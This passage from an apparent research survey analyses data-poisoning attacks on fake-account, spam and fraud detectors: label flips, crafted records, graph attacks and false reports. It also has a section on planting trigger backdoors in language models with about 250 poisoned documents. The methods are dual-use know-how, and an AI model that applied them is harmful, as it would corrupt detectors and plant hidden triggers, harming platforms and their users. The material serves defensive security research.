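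Price concluded that the detector must be sensitive to a specific set of accounts, which some of the random samples included. If so, an attacker who found those accounts might lower accuracy by as much as 50% with fewer than a hundred poisoned records. Price lacked the computing power to search for the most damaging accounts. It is also possible that fitting the linear model sometimes failed, whichever accounts were in the sample. Retraining the detector on the samples that gave the lowest accuracy, and checking each time that the fitting had finished properly, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

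## How few changes are enough when they are chosen well

Other researchers have run the kind of search that Price could not, using handwritten digits, photographs, census records and similar data. Well-chosen changes often did far more damage than the same number of random ones, but on some data even the strongest known attacks achieved little.

### Choosing which labels to flip

In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022) compared random and chosen label flips at equal budgets. Their white-box attacker wants a support vector machine to make as many errors as possible. Finding the best set of flips would take too long, so they tested four approximate methods.

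One shortcut is to look for label flips that the original classifier fits badly and another classifier fits well. Training selects the classifier that best fits the data, so the flips cause it to select the other one.

A second shortcut is designed to turn the boundary between the classes as far as possible. It draws a random line through the data and gives priority to flipping records of one class on one side and records of the other class on the other side. In a fake-account classifier, a turned boundary could miss fakes at one end and flag genuine accounts at the other, which is what the attacker in this threat model wants. Xiao and colleagues report only the total error, so their results do not show whether both kinds of error rose.

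The most damaging shortcut was also the slowest. It builds sets of flipped labels one label at a time, retrains the classifier to test each candidate, and keeps the sets that cause the most errors.

One experiment used 500 training records from each of five public datasets and flipped 20% of the labels. The error rose to almost 50%, about the same as random guessing, when the four shortcuts chose which labels to flip. Random flips barely raised it to 30%. On a smaller constructed dataset, flipping 20 of 200 labels raised the error from 2.5% to 21.75%. That increase of 19.25 points is close to the most that the same number of flips could add to the error of the benchmark learner, which makes the fewest training mistakes. Its limit is 20 points.

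An attacker may not need to search for the best labels to flip. Flipping the labels of the records furthest from the boundary worked fairly well against linear support vector machines, though not against those with curved boundaries. For the ideal rule described earlier, by contrast, the most efficient records to flip were in groups that are almost evenly mixed. The difference probably comes from how the learners treat distant records. A support vector machine's penalty grows with a record's distance on the wrong side of the boundary, so a distant mislabelled record can shift a straight boundary a lot, while a curved boundary can bend around it.

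An attacker might therefore relabel the most blatant bots to poison a linear detector, and borderline accounts to poison a more flexible one. A human reviewer would catch the first attack more easily.

### One crafted record

Inserting a record gives the attacker more freedom than flipping a label, because the attacker can also choose the features. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) trained linear classifiers on 100 images to tell apart pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, and then added one image to the training data.

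The attack starts with a copy of a random 7 labeled "1". As in Mei and Zhu's attack on features, the attacker then changes the pixels step by step in the most damaging direction, which is measured here on a separate set of images. By the end, the lower part of the 7 has straightened and the image looks more like a 1.

The error rose from 2–5% at the start of the search to 15–20% at the end. The starting figures already include the harm from the mislabelled copy, so they are the error after one random insertion. The table compares the two experiments.

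| Attack | Changes | Error with random changes | Error with chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping labels, five datasets | 20% of labels | barely 30% | almost 50% |
| Inserting one digit | 1 image added to 100 | 2–5% | 15–20% |

One image in 101 raised the error by at least 10 points, whereas the benchmark learner could lose only 1 point on its training records. These were example runs, and results varied widely when Biggio and colleagues repeated the attack on other random samples.

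The small training set probably made the attack easier. The classifier learns a weight for each of an image's 784 pixels, and only 100 honest images leave many combinations of those weights almost unconstrained, so a single crafted record can change them. One record would have far less influence on a classifier with ten features trained on a million accounts.

### Teaching a filter to block ordinary mail

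Both experiments measured total error. Barreno and colleagues show more clearly how poisoning can raise false positives, with an example in which spam padded with ordinary words trains a filter to block ordinary mail. Nelson and colleagues attacked the SpamBayes filter this way in 2008. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) cites the 2008 work as evidence that such messages significantly lower a filter's accuracy.

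A hypothetical example shows why this takes few messages. Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 genuine messages and 5,000 spam messages. The word "meeting" appears in 100 of the genuine messages and 10 of the spam messages, so it is strong evidence that a message is genuine. The attacker then sends 200 spam messages that each contain a long list of ordinary words, including "meeting". Once the filter has trained on these too, the word appears in 210 of 5,200 spam messages (4%) and 100 of 5,000 genuine ones (2%), which makes it evidence of spam.

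The same 200 messages, equal to 2% of the original training set, have this effect on every word on the list that is as rare as "meeting". It would take far more messages to affect a very common word such as "the" this much, but a genuine email usually contains many rarer words, and their scores add up.

A fake-account classifier would be open to the same attack if it had thousands of yes-or-no features, such as whether an account follows a particular football club or newspaper. Bots that each follow a thousand popular accounts would train it to rate anyone who follows those accounts as more likely to be fake. Features such as account age and posting rate are harder to attack this way, because each bot can have only one age and one posting rate.

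### Steering the learner towards a chosen model

A direct search for the most damaging records can get stuck on a mediocre attack. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore start from a target model chosen in advance, as Mei and Zhu did for label flips, and look for records that will make the learner produce it. Their attack, for an attacker who can insert any valid record, works as follows:

1. Train a model on the clean data and any poisoned records added so far.
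2. Find the record, with its label, on which this model's penalty exceeds the target's penalty by the most.
3. Add that record to the training set.
4. Repeat until the trained model is close enough to the target.

The target model handles each new record much better than the current model does. For learners with a convex penalty, the researchers prove that the trained model gets ever closer to the target if some training set could produce that target.

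They also prove a lower bound on the number of records the attacker needs. Leaving out a term that discourages large weights, it has this form:

k ≥ (L(target) − L(other)) / M

Here L is a model's total penalty on the clean data, "other" is any competing model, and M is the most by which a single record's penalty can be lower under the target model than under that competitor. The attacker's records must make up for the target model's worse fit to the clean data. If its total penalty on that data is 600 higher than the clean model's, and no record can favour it by more than 4, the attacker needs at least 150 records, however well chosen.

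If the penalty is the number of mistakes, M is at most 1, which gives the benchmark's limit for insertions. If the penalty for a single record can grow large, M is larger and the attacker may need far fewer insertions.

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues tested the attack on a linear support vector machine with two datasets. One had 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7, and the other, called Dogfish, had 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. When trained without poisoned data, the classifier was 98.9% accurate on the digits and 98.5% accurate on Dogfish.

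| Training data | Error of the target model | Records inserted | Share of the clean set | Lower bound on records | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | about 5% | 1,737 | 13% | 874 | 94.6% |
| Digits | about 10% | 5,458 | 42% | 3,850 | 90.2% |
| Digits | about 15% | 6,192 | 48% | 4,904 | 85.9% |
| Dogfish | about 10% | 32 | 1.8% | 15 | 89.8% |
| Dogfish | about 20% | 89 | 4.9% | 45 | 82.0% |
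| Dogfish | about 30% | 169 | 9.4% | 83 | 71.7% |

The lower bound applies only to the particular model that the attack produced. Another model with the same accuracy might take fewer insertions to reach, so 15 insertions may not be the minimum for lowering Dogfish accuracy to 90%. The attacker used about twice the provable minimum on Dogfish, so a better attack aimed at the same model could save at most about half of the records.

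The digits were much harder to poison here than in Biggio and colleagues' experiment. In their experiment, with 100 training images, one insertion raised the error to 15–20%. Here, with 13,007 images, 1,737 insertions raised it to only 5.4%. The more damaging attack inserted fewer images and a smaller share of the training set, so neither measure alone explains the difference. Results from very small training sets may not apply to large ones.

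An attacker can also target one group of people. The same researchers attacked a classifier that uses census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They clustered similar people and chose a cluster of low earners, all of whom the clean classifier had classified correctly. After they inserted 1,866 examples into a training set of 15,682, the classifier was right about only 0.5% of that cluster. Any attack that produces the same model needs at least 1,667 insertions, so theirs was close to the smallest possible. A similar attack on a fake-account classifier would make it flag nearly everyone in a chosen group, such as football fans.

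### When linear models resist

These differences between datasets also appear when the attack budget is the same. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran four leading attacks against linear classifiers without defences. Each attack could insert records equal to 3% of the clean training set. The table gives the highest error any of the attacks caused in a support vector machine.

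| Training data | Rise in error from 3% insertion |
|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | less than 4 points |
| Handwritten 6s and 9s | less than 4 points |
| Dogfish | about 9 points |
| Enron emails | more than 30 points |

The four attacks did about equally well on any given dataset, which suggests that the differences come mostly from the data. But the attacks might all share a weakness, so the researchers also analysed the best possible attack. They proved that a linear classifier can resist poisoning under three conditions:

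- The two classes are far apart.
- The records within each class vary little.
- The set of records that the attacker is able to insert is small.

The effect of poisoning depends on how the data look along the direction in which the classifier separates the classes. Differences between the classes can protect the classifier only if it uses them. An extreme record does the most harm if it is extreme in a feature with a large weight.

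A classifier that is highly accurate on clean data can still be vulnerable to poisoning. The researchers made the Enron emails easier to classify by removing the 3% nearest the boundary, and the attacks still raised the error by more than 30 points. Their attacks had little effect on the census data, even though its clean classifier was less accurate than most of the others. The earlier attack on a cluster of low earners used the same kind of data, although it inserted about 12% poisoned data rather than 3%. A dataset that resists a general attack may therefore still be vulnerable to an attack on one group.

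Fake-account data seem more likely to meet the conditions for vulnerability than those for resistance. In Katyal's Twitter data, for example, posting rates vary widely and the two classes overlap. The range of possible records is also large when a detector uses raw counts, since an account can have 2 followers or 2 million. Taking logarithms or capping each feature would shrink that range. However, none of these attacks was tested on account data, and a detector that combines many features may separate the classes much better than any one feature does.

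In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) derive a threshold for the ratio of poisoned to clean data, below which an attacker cannot reach certain target models, however well the poisoned records are chosen. One way to see why is to think of each training record as pushing the model's weights in some direction, with training stopping where the pushes cancel out. If the clean records push the weights away from the attacker's target, the poisoned records have to push back just as hard to keep them there. When there is a limit to how hard each poisoned record can push, too few of them cannot do this.

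The effect of a budget is therefore less gradual than one would expect from the average loss per poisoned record. An attacker just below the threshold might have to choose a different target, perhaps a much less damaging one.

### Neural networks and newer models for tables

Lu and colleagues observed in 2023 that general attacks were still fairly ineffective against modern neural networks, although their own attack did significantly better than earlier ones. The convergence proof by Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues depends on convex penalties, which neural networks do not have. Searching for the best poisoned records also takes more computation when each training run is long.

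Researchers still often test simpler attacks. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), for example, compares two representative attacks and leaves optimised poisoning for future work, so its results cannot show how few changes a well-informed attacker would need.

Attacks on single predictions have received more attention. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that reporting average success over randomly chosen targets, as is usual, hides large differences in how hard each target is to attack. They developed measures that predict this difficulty using only information about the clean model. The easy targets matter most to a bot operator, who with 10,000 fake accounts can choose to protect those that need the fewest poisoned records.

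Account records are usually tables of numbers. A tabular foundation model, a new kind of model already trained on many other tables, takes the labelled records as part of its input when it makes a prediction, so it can skip the usual training step. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examines targeted attacks on those labelled records. If a platform used such a model, poisoned records could affect its decisions as soon as they entered the table, without any retraining.

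### Adding accounts to a network

Some detectors classify an account by its connections, so adding an account or link changes their data even if every label stays the same.

Xu, Du and Zeng (2020), in *Attacking Graph-Based Classification without Changing Existing Connections*, attacked a method that scores each account in a network partly by its neighbours' scores. The method starts each labelled fake at 0.4, each labelled genuine account at −0.4, and most other accounts at 0. It then repeatedly recalculates every account's score as its starting score plus a small fraction of its neighbours' scores. Once the scores settle, it classifies accounts with positive scores as fake.

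The attacker creates new accounts and links each one both to genuine accounts and to existing fakes they want to protect. The genuine neighbours bring the new account's score below zero. The new account then lowers the scores of the protected fakes.

In the experiments, the detector gave new accounts a slightly suspicious starting score of 0.1 and added 1% of each neighbour's score. To bring its score below zero, a new account therefore needed neighbours whose scores added up to less than −10. If 20 of its neighbours were genuine and the fakes contributed nothing, the genuine ones had to average below −0.5. Even a labelled genuine account started at −0.4, so the attacker needed well-connected accounts whose own neighbours had lowered their scores further.

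Xu, Du and Zeng tested this on two networks, each with 100 labelled fakes, 100 labelled genuine accounts and 100 fakes to protect from detection. In a network of 67,392 Enron email addresses, they added 90 accounts with 40 links each, which increased the number of accounts by 0.13% and the number of links by about 1%. The detector missed all the added accounts and all the protected fakes.

On a Facebook network of 8,078 accounts, the attack hid at most about half of the protected fakes. The average account there had 44 connections, compared with 11 in the Enron network, so a fake's original neighbours had more influence on its score.

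Adding more accounts sometimes made the attack less effective. To avoid suspicion, the attacker allowed at most 20 new accounts to link to any existing one. Once the most useful genuine accounts reached that limit, later accounts had to link to less useful neighbours. On Facebook, when each new account had either 30 or 70 links, adding 130 or more accounts protected none of the chosen fakes.

The attack also worked with incomplete knowledge. On the Enron network, an attacker who knew only 40% of the labels and had the wrong value for the neighbours' influence still hid 80% of the protected fakes with 50 new accounts. But the attacker knew the network and which accounts were fake, and the experiment assumed that popular genuine accounts would accept the new links. Earlier researchers had also created the fakes in both networks by copying the genuine accounts and their links, and real fakes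 may have quite different connections.

This attack changes the data the detector uses for inference, the step in which it classifies accounts. It does not change the 200 labelled accounts, and the detector has no separate training step for the new accounts to corrupt. The attack is therefore closer to evasion than to poisoning as defined here, even though the attacker's method and budget resemble those of insertion.

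With a graph neural network, which learns how to combine information from an account's neighbours, the same new accounts could affect inference immediately and also poison training if the platform later retrained the model on the enlarged network. Xu, Du and Zeng cite earlier work that added accounts to the training network to reduce a graph neural network's accuracy on unlabelled accounts.

Attacks designed for bot detectors have mostly targeted inference. *My Brother Helps Me* (2023) adds one new account and links it to the bot the attacker wants to protect. On Cresci-2015, an older collection of Twitter accounts, the detection rate for the added accounts was as low as 0.06%. The study explicitly distinguishes its method from training-set poisoning.

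*RoBCtrl* (2025) lowered the performance of detectors based on graph neural networks by connecting bots to more real users. The distribution of links per account changed only slightly, so a defender looking for accounts with unusually many links would probably not notice. These results show that connections are easy to manipulate, but they do not measure how much worse a retrained detector would perform on other accounts.

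### Does the number or the share matter?

In a language model, the number of poisoned documents can matter much more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

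The attack was a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular phrase, called a trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random words and word fragments. The attacker wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size and failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so the same 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

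Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. They trained an existing model further so that a trigger would make it switch from English to German, and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when they fine-tuned a chatbot to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

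Adding clean text does little to dilute a trigger attack, unlike an attack that lowers accuracy in general, because almost no honest document contains the trigger. The model therefore gets almost no examples of the correct response to it. An attacker who wants to change how a classifier treats ordinary accounts, by contrast, has to outweigh the honest records of those accounts.

In the earlier group of 100 records resembling lena_0417, 60 were fake, and relabelling 11 of those as genuine was enough for the ideal rule to pass the whole group. If the platform collects ten times as much data, the group grows to 1,000 records with 600 fakes. The attacker must then relabel 101 records, which is almost ten times as many but nearly the same share of the group.

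Suppose the attacker inserts 50 fake accounts labelled "genuine" whose profiles all contain a sequence of symbols that nobody else uses. These may teach a classifier to pass any account with those symbols, whether the training set has 10,000 records or 10 million. The attack is more likely to work if the learner picks up rare patterns, and it would fail if the learner ignores patterns with fewer than 100 examples.

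According to the Lethal Dose Conjecture, as Suya, Zhang and colleagues describe it, a training set of N records can tolerate roughly N/n poisoned ones in a targeted attack, where n is the number of clean records the most efficient learner would need to classify the target correctly. If one record in 1,000 resembles the target and the learner needs to see only one of them, n is about 1,000. A set of a million records could then tolerate about 1,000 poisoned ones, which is also the number of clean records that resemble the target. On this reading, the number of poisoned records an attacker needs depends on how many clean records resemble the target, and the size of the whole training set matters only because it affects that number.

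The 250-document finding is therefore not evidence that 250 records could ruin a fake-account classifier. A backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour intact, so the usual tests may miss it. An indiscriminate attack, however, has to lower accuracy on ordinary accounts, and *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) notes that a customer who validated a model trained by someone else would detect most such attacks.

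A backdoor could still achieve half of this attacker's aim. An operator who controls many of a network's fake profiles could add the trigger to all of those profiles and sharply raise the false negative rate. Raising the false positive rate is harder, because the operator cannot add an invented trigger to other people's accounts. The operator could instead use a trait that many genuine users already have, but those users' correctly labeled records would dilute the poisoned ones.

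## Who can alter the training data in practice

In most experiments so far, the attacker could edit the training set directly. On a real platform, only employees and intruders can do that. Everyone else has to influence the sources of the labels, and each source allows only certain kinds of change.

### Where the labels come from

Facebook's system shows that a single classifier can have several sources of training data. The version Xu and colleagues described in 2021 trains in two stages. In the first, a neural network learns from a huge number of easily obtained labels and condenses each account's 20,000 or more features into 32 numbers. In the second, a small set of decision trees, which produces the final score, learns from those numbers and from labels that Facebook's reviewers assigned by hand.

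The first stage uses about 32 million accounts labelled abusive, most of them as fakes, and 260 million labelled benign. The abusive labels come from three sources:

- Automated rules supply more than half. They catch accounts that send friend requests too quickly, for example.
- Signatures of known attacks, such as waves of phishing, supply about 10%.
- User reports supply the rest, which must be less than 40%.

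The benign accounts are a random sample of active accounts that none of these sources had marked as abusive. The second stage uses only 120,000 abusive and 120,000 benign accounts, and reviewers look at hundreds of signals before labelling each of these accounts. Reviewers also decide appeals from users whose accounts the system has acted against, and these decisions become labels.

The table lists what an outsider could try with each source. Everything in it except the descriptions of the sources is inference, because Xu and colleagues did not test any of these attacks.

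| Source of the label | What an outsider could do | Error it would raise | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User reports | Report genuine accounts as fake | False positives | Other sources supply most of the labels |
| Rules and past enforcement | Let the platform catch fakes that resemble a genuine group | False positives | Each record costs the attacker an account |
| No action against the account | Keep fakes undetected until the platform samples them as genuine | False negatives | The sample is random and very large |
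| Staff review | Create fakes that convince a reviewer | False negatives | Reviewers see few of the platform's accounts |
| Appeals | Appeal when the platform removes a fake | False negatives | A reviewer decides each appeal |
| Public research datasets | Change the source before researchers collect it | Either | The chance ends once the data are collected |

The attacker in Kantartopoulos and colleagues' experiment relabels fakes at random, which none of these routes allows an outsider to do. The closest equivalents are a successful appeal, which can change "fake" to "genuine", and a false report, which can do the reverse. Both require separate work for each account, but they let the attacker choose the accounts.

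Some of Facebook's automated labels come from earlier versions of its detection models. If poisoning made one version label football fans' accounts as fake, those labels could train the next version, even after the attacker had stopped.

Public datasets matter mainly for academic detectors such as Botometer. An outsider could change a dataset after publication only by replacing the copy that researchers download. But if a dataset lists only account names and labels, and researchers collect the profiles themselves, the owners of the listed accounts can still change the features.

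Judging by price, hired labelling seems to be the weak point, and the sizes of Facebook's two training sets partly support this. Changing 1% of the labels takes 2,400 changes in the second stage, compared with about 2.9 million in the first. A dishonest reviewer could therefore have much more effect per label than someone who files false reports. But reviewers are insiders, so an outsider would have to bribe or deceive one.

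### How many accounts it would take

Xu and colleagues argue that poisoning their system would be impractical. An attacker would need thousands of fakes for some to enter the first-stage sample as benign accounts, and tens of thousands to reach the second stage. Rules and reviewers would easily notice so many accounts. The attacker would also have to give the accounts very specific feature values, which is difficult when the features depend on the accounts' neighbours.

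Getting into the first stage may be easier than this argument implies. It is based on a sample of 30 million labels, less than 2% of Facebook's accounts, but the paper's list of datasets includes 260 million benign accounts, about 13% of two billion users. At that rate, an operator with 10,000 undetected fakes would expect about 1,300 to enter the training set as genuine, and an operator with only 100 would expect about 13.

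Those 1,300 records would probably have little effect on overall accuracy, because the sample already contains many more records mislabeled by accident. Xu and colleagues estimate that 3.8% of Facebook accounts were abusive during their evaluation, even with all the detection systems running. At that rate, a random sample of 260 million accounts would include almost 10 million abusive ones. Excluding accounts that other systems had already caught would lower this number, but probably not to anywhere near 1,300.

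The second stage is much harder to reach. If reviewers chose their 240,000 accounts at random from two billion, they would see about one account in 8,300. The operator's 10,000 fakes would contribute about one record, and a reviewer would probably label it correctly.

Xu and colleagues' argument concerns fake accounts that pass as benign, not false reports against genuine users. An attacker who files false reports does not need to create convincing profiles or manipulate any features, because the reported accounts already have the features of genuine users.

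A campaign of false reports spread across the whole network would still achieve little. Reviewers checked a random sample of the approximate labels and found that 5–10% were already wrong. Labelling another 100,000 genuine accounts as abusive would raise that share by only about 0.3 percentage points.

An attacker could do more damage by concentrating the reports on one group. Suppose Facebook has 500,000 very active football fans (an invented figure), an attacker reports 100,000 of them, and every report becomes a label. The benign sample would include about 13% of the other 400,000, or 52,000 accounts. The first stage would train on almost twice as many football fans labelled abusive as labelled benign.

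The second stage might not correct this. A random sample of 240,000 accounts would include only about 60 of the football fans, and the trees' only information about them would be the 32 numbers learned in the first stage. More generally, Xu and colleagues found that differences in a classifier's performance between groups of users are closely linked to bias in its training data, although they found no significant differences in the data used for their paper.

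This example assumes that one report is enough to produce a label. The attack would be much harder on a platform that requires several independent reports, or checks reports before labeling an account.

### When the attacker supplies the labels

A detector is especially vulnerable to poisoning if its labels come from the people it is meant to catch. Wang, Wang and colleagues examined such a case in *Man vs. Machine* (2014), on Weibo, a Chinese network similar to Twitter. Two websites, ZhuBaJie and SanDaHa, paid people to repost spam or follow customers' accounts. To attract workers, the sites published records of completed tasks, including the Weibo accounts used for them.

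The researchers identified 28,947 active worker accounts from these records and used them as the positive class. The websites' administrators could therefore poison the training set by adding false entries to their own records. The researchers did not find that anyone had done this, but simulated the effects.

Each experiment trained a classifier on 14,000 accounts labelled as workers and 14,000 labelled as ordinary users, then tested it on an equal number of other, correctly labelled accounts. The four most accurate classifiers were a random forest, a decision tree and two support vector machines with different kinds of curved boundary.

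In the first attack, the administrators add ordinary accounts to the list of workers. The researchers varied the number from one per 100 real workers to one per real worker. At the highest level, ordinary accounts make up half of the worker class and a quarter of the whole training set. In the second attack, the administrators leave the labels alone but make all their workers behave more like ordinary users. The table compares the learners. For the second attack, it covers workers who alter the three groups of features that are easiest to change.

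| Learner | Clean false positive and false negative rates | Rise in false positive rate at the highest injection level | Both rates after altered behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 6.2% and 3.4% | more than 10 points | 5.8% and 4.2% |
| Decision tree | 6.7% and 6.8% | more than 10 points | 8.3% and 8.5% |
| Support vector machine, polynomial | 7.9% and 12.1% | less than 5 points | 7.7% and 15.2% |
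| Support vector machine, radial | 7.7% and 10.1% | no figure given | 8.6% and 13.2% |

Injection raised the false negative rate by less than 2 points. When half the test set is workers, a 10-point rise in the false positive rate lowers accuracy by 5 points. That loss is modest given that a quarter of the training records are false, as one would expect from an attack that picks its records at random.

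Injection was more effective when the administrators chose which accounts to inject. Workers' posts rarely receive comments, so the classifier treats comments as a sign of an ordinary user. When the administrators injected only accounts with comments on more than half of their posts, the classifier began to flag other users with similarly commented posts. Injecting accounts with fewer than 150 followers had a similar effect. Injecting chosen accounts could raise the error rate by more than 20 percentage points.

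Wang and colleagues also tried the reverse, adding workers to the ordinary class. This raised the false negative rate for all four learners, but the random forest still missed the fewest workers. Because the random forest was the best at resisting this attack but among the worst at resisting the other, a defender who picks a learner for its robustness needs to know which error the attacker is likely to cause.

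More accurate detectors were not always more resistant to poisoning. Wang and colleagues trained separate classifiers to find "professionals", the 9% of workers who had completed more than 100 tasks each. The random forest was 99% accurate on this group, but poisoning had a larger relative effect on the professional classifiers than on those for all workers. They attribute this to the models fitting a small, uniform group so closely.

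The second attack did much less harm. Its largest effect on any learner was about 4 points, even though it altered the behaviour of the test accounts as well as the training accounts, which makes it partly an evasion attack. Altered behaviour makes the two classes more alike but, unlike injection, does not make the training labels conflict with the truth.

The websites would also have to weigh the harm to their own business. They could easily make workers wait between tasks, so that the workers' posts came in fewer bursts. Making the workers' accounts show ordinary conversations would be harder, and rejecting every suspicious-looking worker would leave too few to spread the spam. False entries in the public records would make it harder for customers to find good workers. A defender could limit the effect of one site's false entries by collecting records from several sites.

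Hiding the records would not fully protect the workers. By late 2013, some sites had begun to restrict access to verified participants, but a defender could still pose as a customer, pay for a task and note which accounts carried it out.

### Harmless messages reported as spam

Few people run a site like ZhuBaJie, but anyone can file a report. *SpamDam* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested false reports on a detector of spam text messages. The detector learns from complaints on Twitter and Weibo, where people post screenshots of spam they have received. An attacker can post screenshots of harmless messages, which the detector will treat as spam.

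The researchers collected 76,577 spam messages from 60,941 social media accounts. They assume that a realistic attacker controls a few hundred accounts and can supply at most 5% of the messages labelled as spam, or about 3,800 in this collection. An attacker with 500 accounts would have to post almost eight messages from each, compared with the average of 1.3 per account in the collection.

The table shows how the detector performed on clean test messages. The first column gives the false reports as a share of all training messages labelled spam.

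| False reports | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.5% | 7.5% |
| 1% | 98.1% | 8.0% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 6.8% |
| 10% | 97.5% | 6.7% |
| 45% | 97.9% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 99.7% | 25.8% |
| 60% | 99.8% | 33.9% |

Within the realistic range, recall fell by at most 1.6 points and the false positive rate hardly changed. Li and colleagues conclude that the attack has a minor effect on their detector.

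Recall fell, and false positives stayed roughly level until half of the spam labels were false. This is puzzling, because labelling harmless messages as spam should make a detector flag more messages, which would raise false positives and, if anything, raise recall. It is also puzzling that most of the fall in recall came with the first 1% of false reports, with little further change up to 45%. Some of this pattern may be variation between training runs.

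The false reports may have had so little effect because they were random tweets, which the researchers used because they had no large collection of harmless text messages to misreport. A language model can probably tell many tweets from text messages, so it could learn to treat the tweets as spam without changing how it treats real messages. An attacker who reported realistic text messages might do more damage.

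False positives would also matter more in use than they did on the test set. Li and colleagues' figures imply that about 91% of the test messages were spam, so flagging 7.5% of the harmless ones barely affected precision. On a network where 5% of accounts are fake, a classifier with the same false positive rate would flag more genuine accounts than fake ones.

In a second, more targeted experiment, the attacker added a brand name, such as "google", to harmless messages before reporting them. With 1% false reports, the detector flagged up to 54% of harmless test messages containing the name, while overall accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. The attack also worked when the attacker added the name to real spam. Reviewers would find those reports correct, so stricter review would not remove them.

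An attacker could do the equivalent with accounts by reporting users who share a visible trait, or by giving that trait to fake accounts and letting the platform catch them. This suits someone who wants to silence a group better than it suits the indiscriminate attacker in this threat model. Still, it suggests that the small loss of overall accuracy in the first experiment is a poor measure of the harm false reports can do.

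### Spam that spreads like ordinary posts

Careful hand labelling prevents false labels, but an attacker can still influence the features. Nilizadeh, Zand and colleagues (2017) studied this in *POISED*, using a detector that classifies Twitter messages by how they spread. Ordinary posts tend to circulate in communities interested in their subject, while spam turns up in communities with no such interest. Without an attack, the detector had 91% precision and 93% recall.

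The simulated attacker controls fake or hijacked accounts in some of the communities and uses them to post each spam message in the same pattern as a popular ordinary message. Human labellers still recognise the spam, so the training labels remain correct, but spam and ordinary posts now spread in more similar ways.

| Communities infiltrated | Type of attack | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
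| None | none | 91% | 93% |
| 30% | Poisoning | 82% | 87% |
| 30% | Evasion | 75% | 52% |

In the poisoning test, the share of spam the detector missed rose from 7% to 13%. Evasion was far more damaging, because the detector had never been trained on spam that spread this way. Retraining on the attacker's messages helped the detector, because those messages were correctly labeled. Even when the attacker had infiltrated every community, F1 was 65% after poisoning, compared with 15% after evasion.

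The 30% is the share of communities infiltrated, not a modification budget in the sense used so far. Within those communities, the simulation altered the spread of every spam message in the data. An attacker with that much reach is hard to imagine on a large network, and the experiment does not show what would happen if only 1% or 5% of the spam messages were altered. Nilizadeh and colleagues classify messages rather than accounts, so their figures do not translate directly into error rates for accounts.

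### Attackers who know little about the system

In all these cases, the attacker can reach the training data but may not know how the classifier uses it. In 2023, Paladini, Monti and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano measured how much that knowledge helps the attacker. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, they used records of real transfers from an Italian bank to simulate attacks on bank-fraud detectors.

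The attacker in these simulations has gained access to 30 customers' accounts and sends fraudulent transfers from them. The bank, not the attacker, assigns the labels, but any fraud the detector misses enters the next training set as legitimate, just as an undetected fake account can enter Facebook's benign sample. Once the detector has retrained, the attacker tries larger transfers.

Before sending a transfer, the attacker tests it on a substitute detector. The black-box attacker trains this substitute on other data and doesn't know the real detector's features, algorithm or retraining schedule. The white-box attacker has an exact copy of the real detector. The table gives the range of average amounts stolen over eight weeks across three strategies, from cautious to greedy, when the bank retrained every two weeks.

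| Detector | Stolen by black-box attacker | Victims protected from black-box attacker | Stolen by white-box attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | €42,000–65,000 | 87–91% | €265,000–347,000 |
| Active learning | €47,000–63,000 | 83–88% | €213,000–328,000 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | €147,000–265,000 | 71–72% | €363,000–468,000 |
| Neural network | €218,000–309,000 | 54–62% | €461,000–555,000 |
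| Logistic regression | €231,000–300,000 | 58–70% | €362,000–871,000 |
| Support vector machine | €187,000–350,000 | 57–67% | €836,000–1,029,000 |

A victim counts as protected once the detector has caught one fraud on the account. None of the white-box attacker's 30 victims was protected, because the attacker had an exact copy of the detector and could see in advance which transfers would pass.

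Surprisingly, a gray-box attacker who knew the features and the retraining schedule, but not the algorithm or training data, did not consistently steal more than the black-box attacker. An attacker who knew the exact model stole much more. The bank lost much less to the black-box attacker when it used a random forest instead of a support vector machine.

These sums include losses from both evasion and poisoning. The attacker steals money with the first transfer that passes, before any retraining. If poisoning caused most of the loss, one might expect a bank that retrained more often to lose more. Paladini and colleagues generally found little difference between weekly and fortnightly retraining. The main exception was the neural network under white-box attack, where losses were almost twice as high with weekly retraining.

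The poisoned transactions in the black-box attacks also made up only about 0.01–0.02% of the total. This is enough to affect how a detector treats 30 customers, but it gives little indication of how many changes would raise its error rate for everyone. The researchers used synthetic frauds and assumed that even the black-box attacker had real bank transfers to practise on, which they admit would be hard to obtain.

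Paladini and colleagues describe white-box access to a bank's detector as "hardly achievable in reality". Such access is probably almost as rare for a large social network. An outsider would have to learn Facebook's features, its training records and its model. Even then, the outsider could not predict every score, because for users with many connections the system computes each feature from a new random sample of up to 50 neighbours each time.

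Wang and colleagues point out that workers could not reverse-engineer a Weibo detector by trial and error, because they would have to create millions of controlled profiles and wait to see which ones the platform banned.

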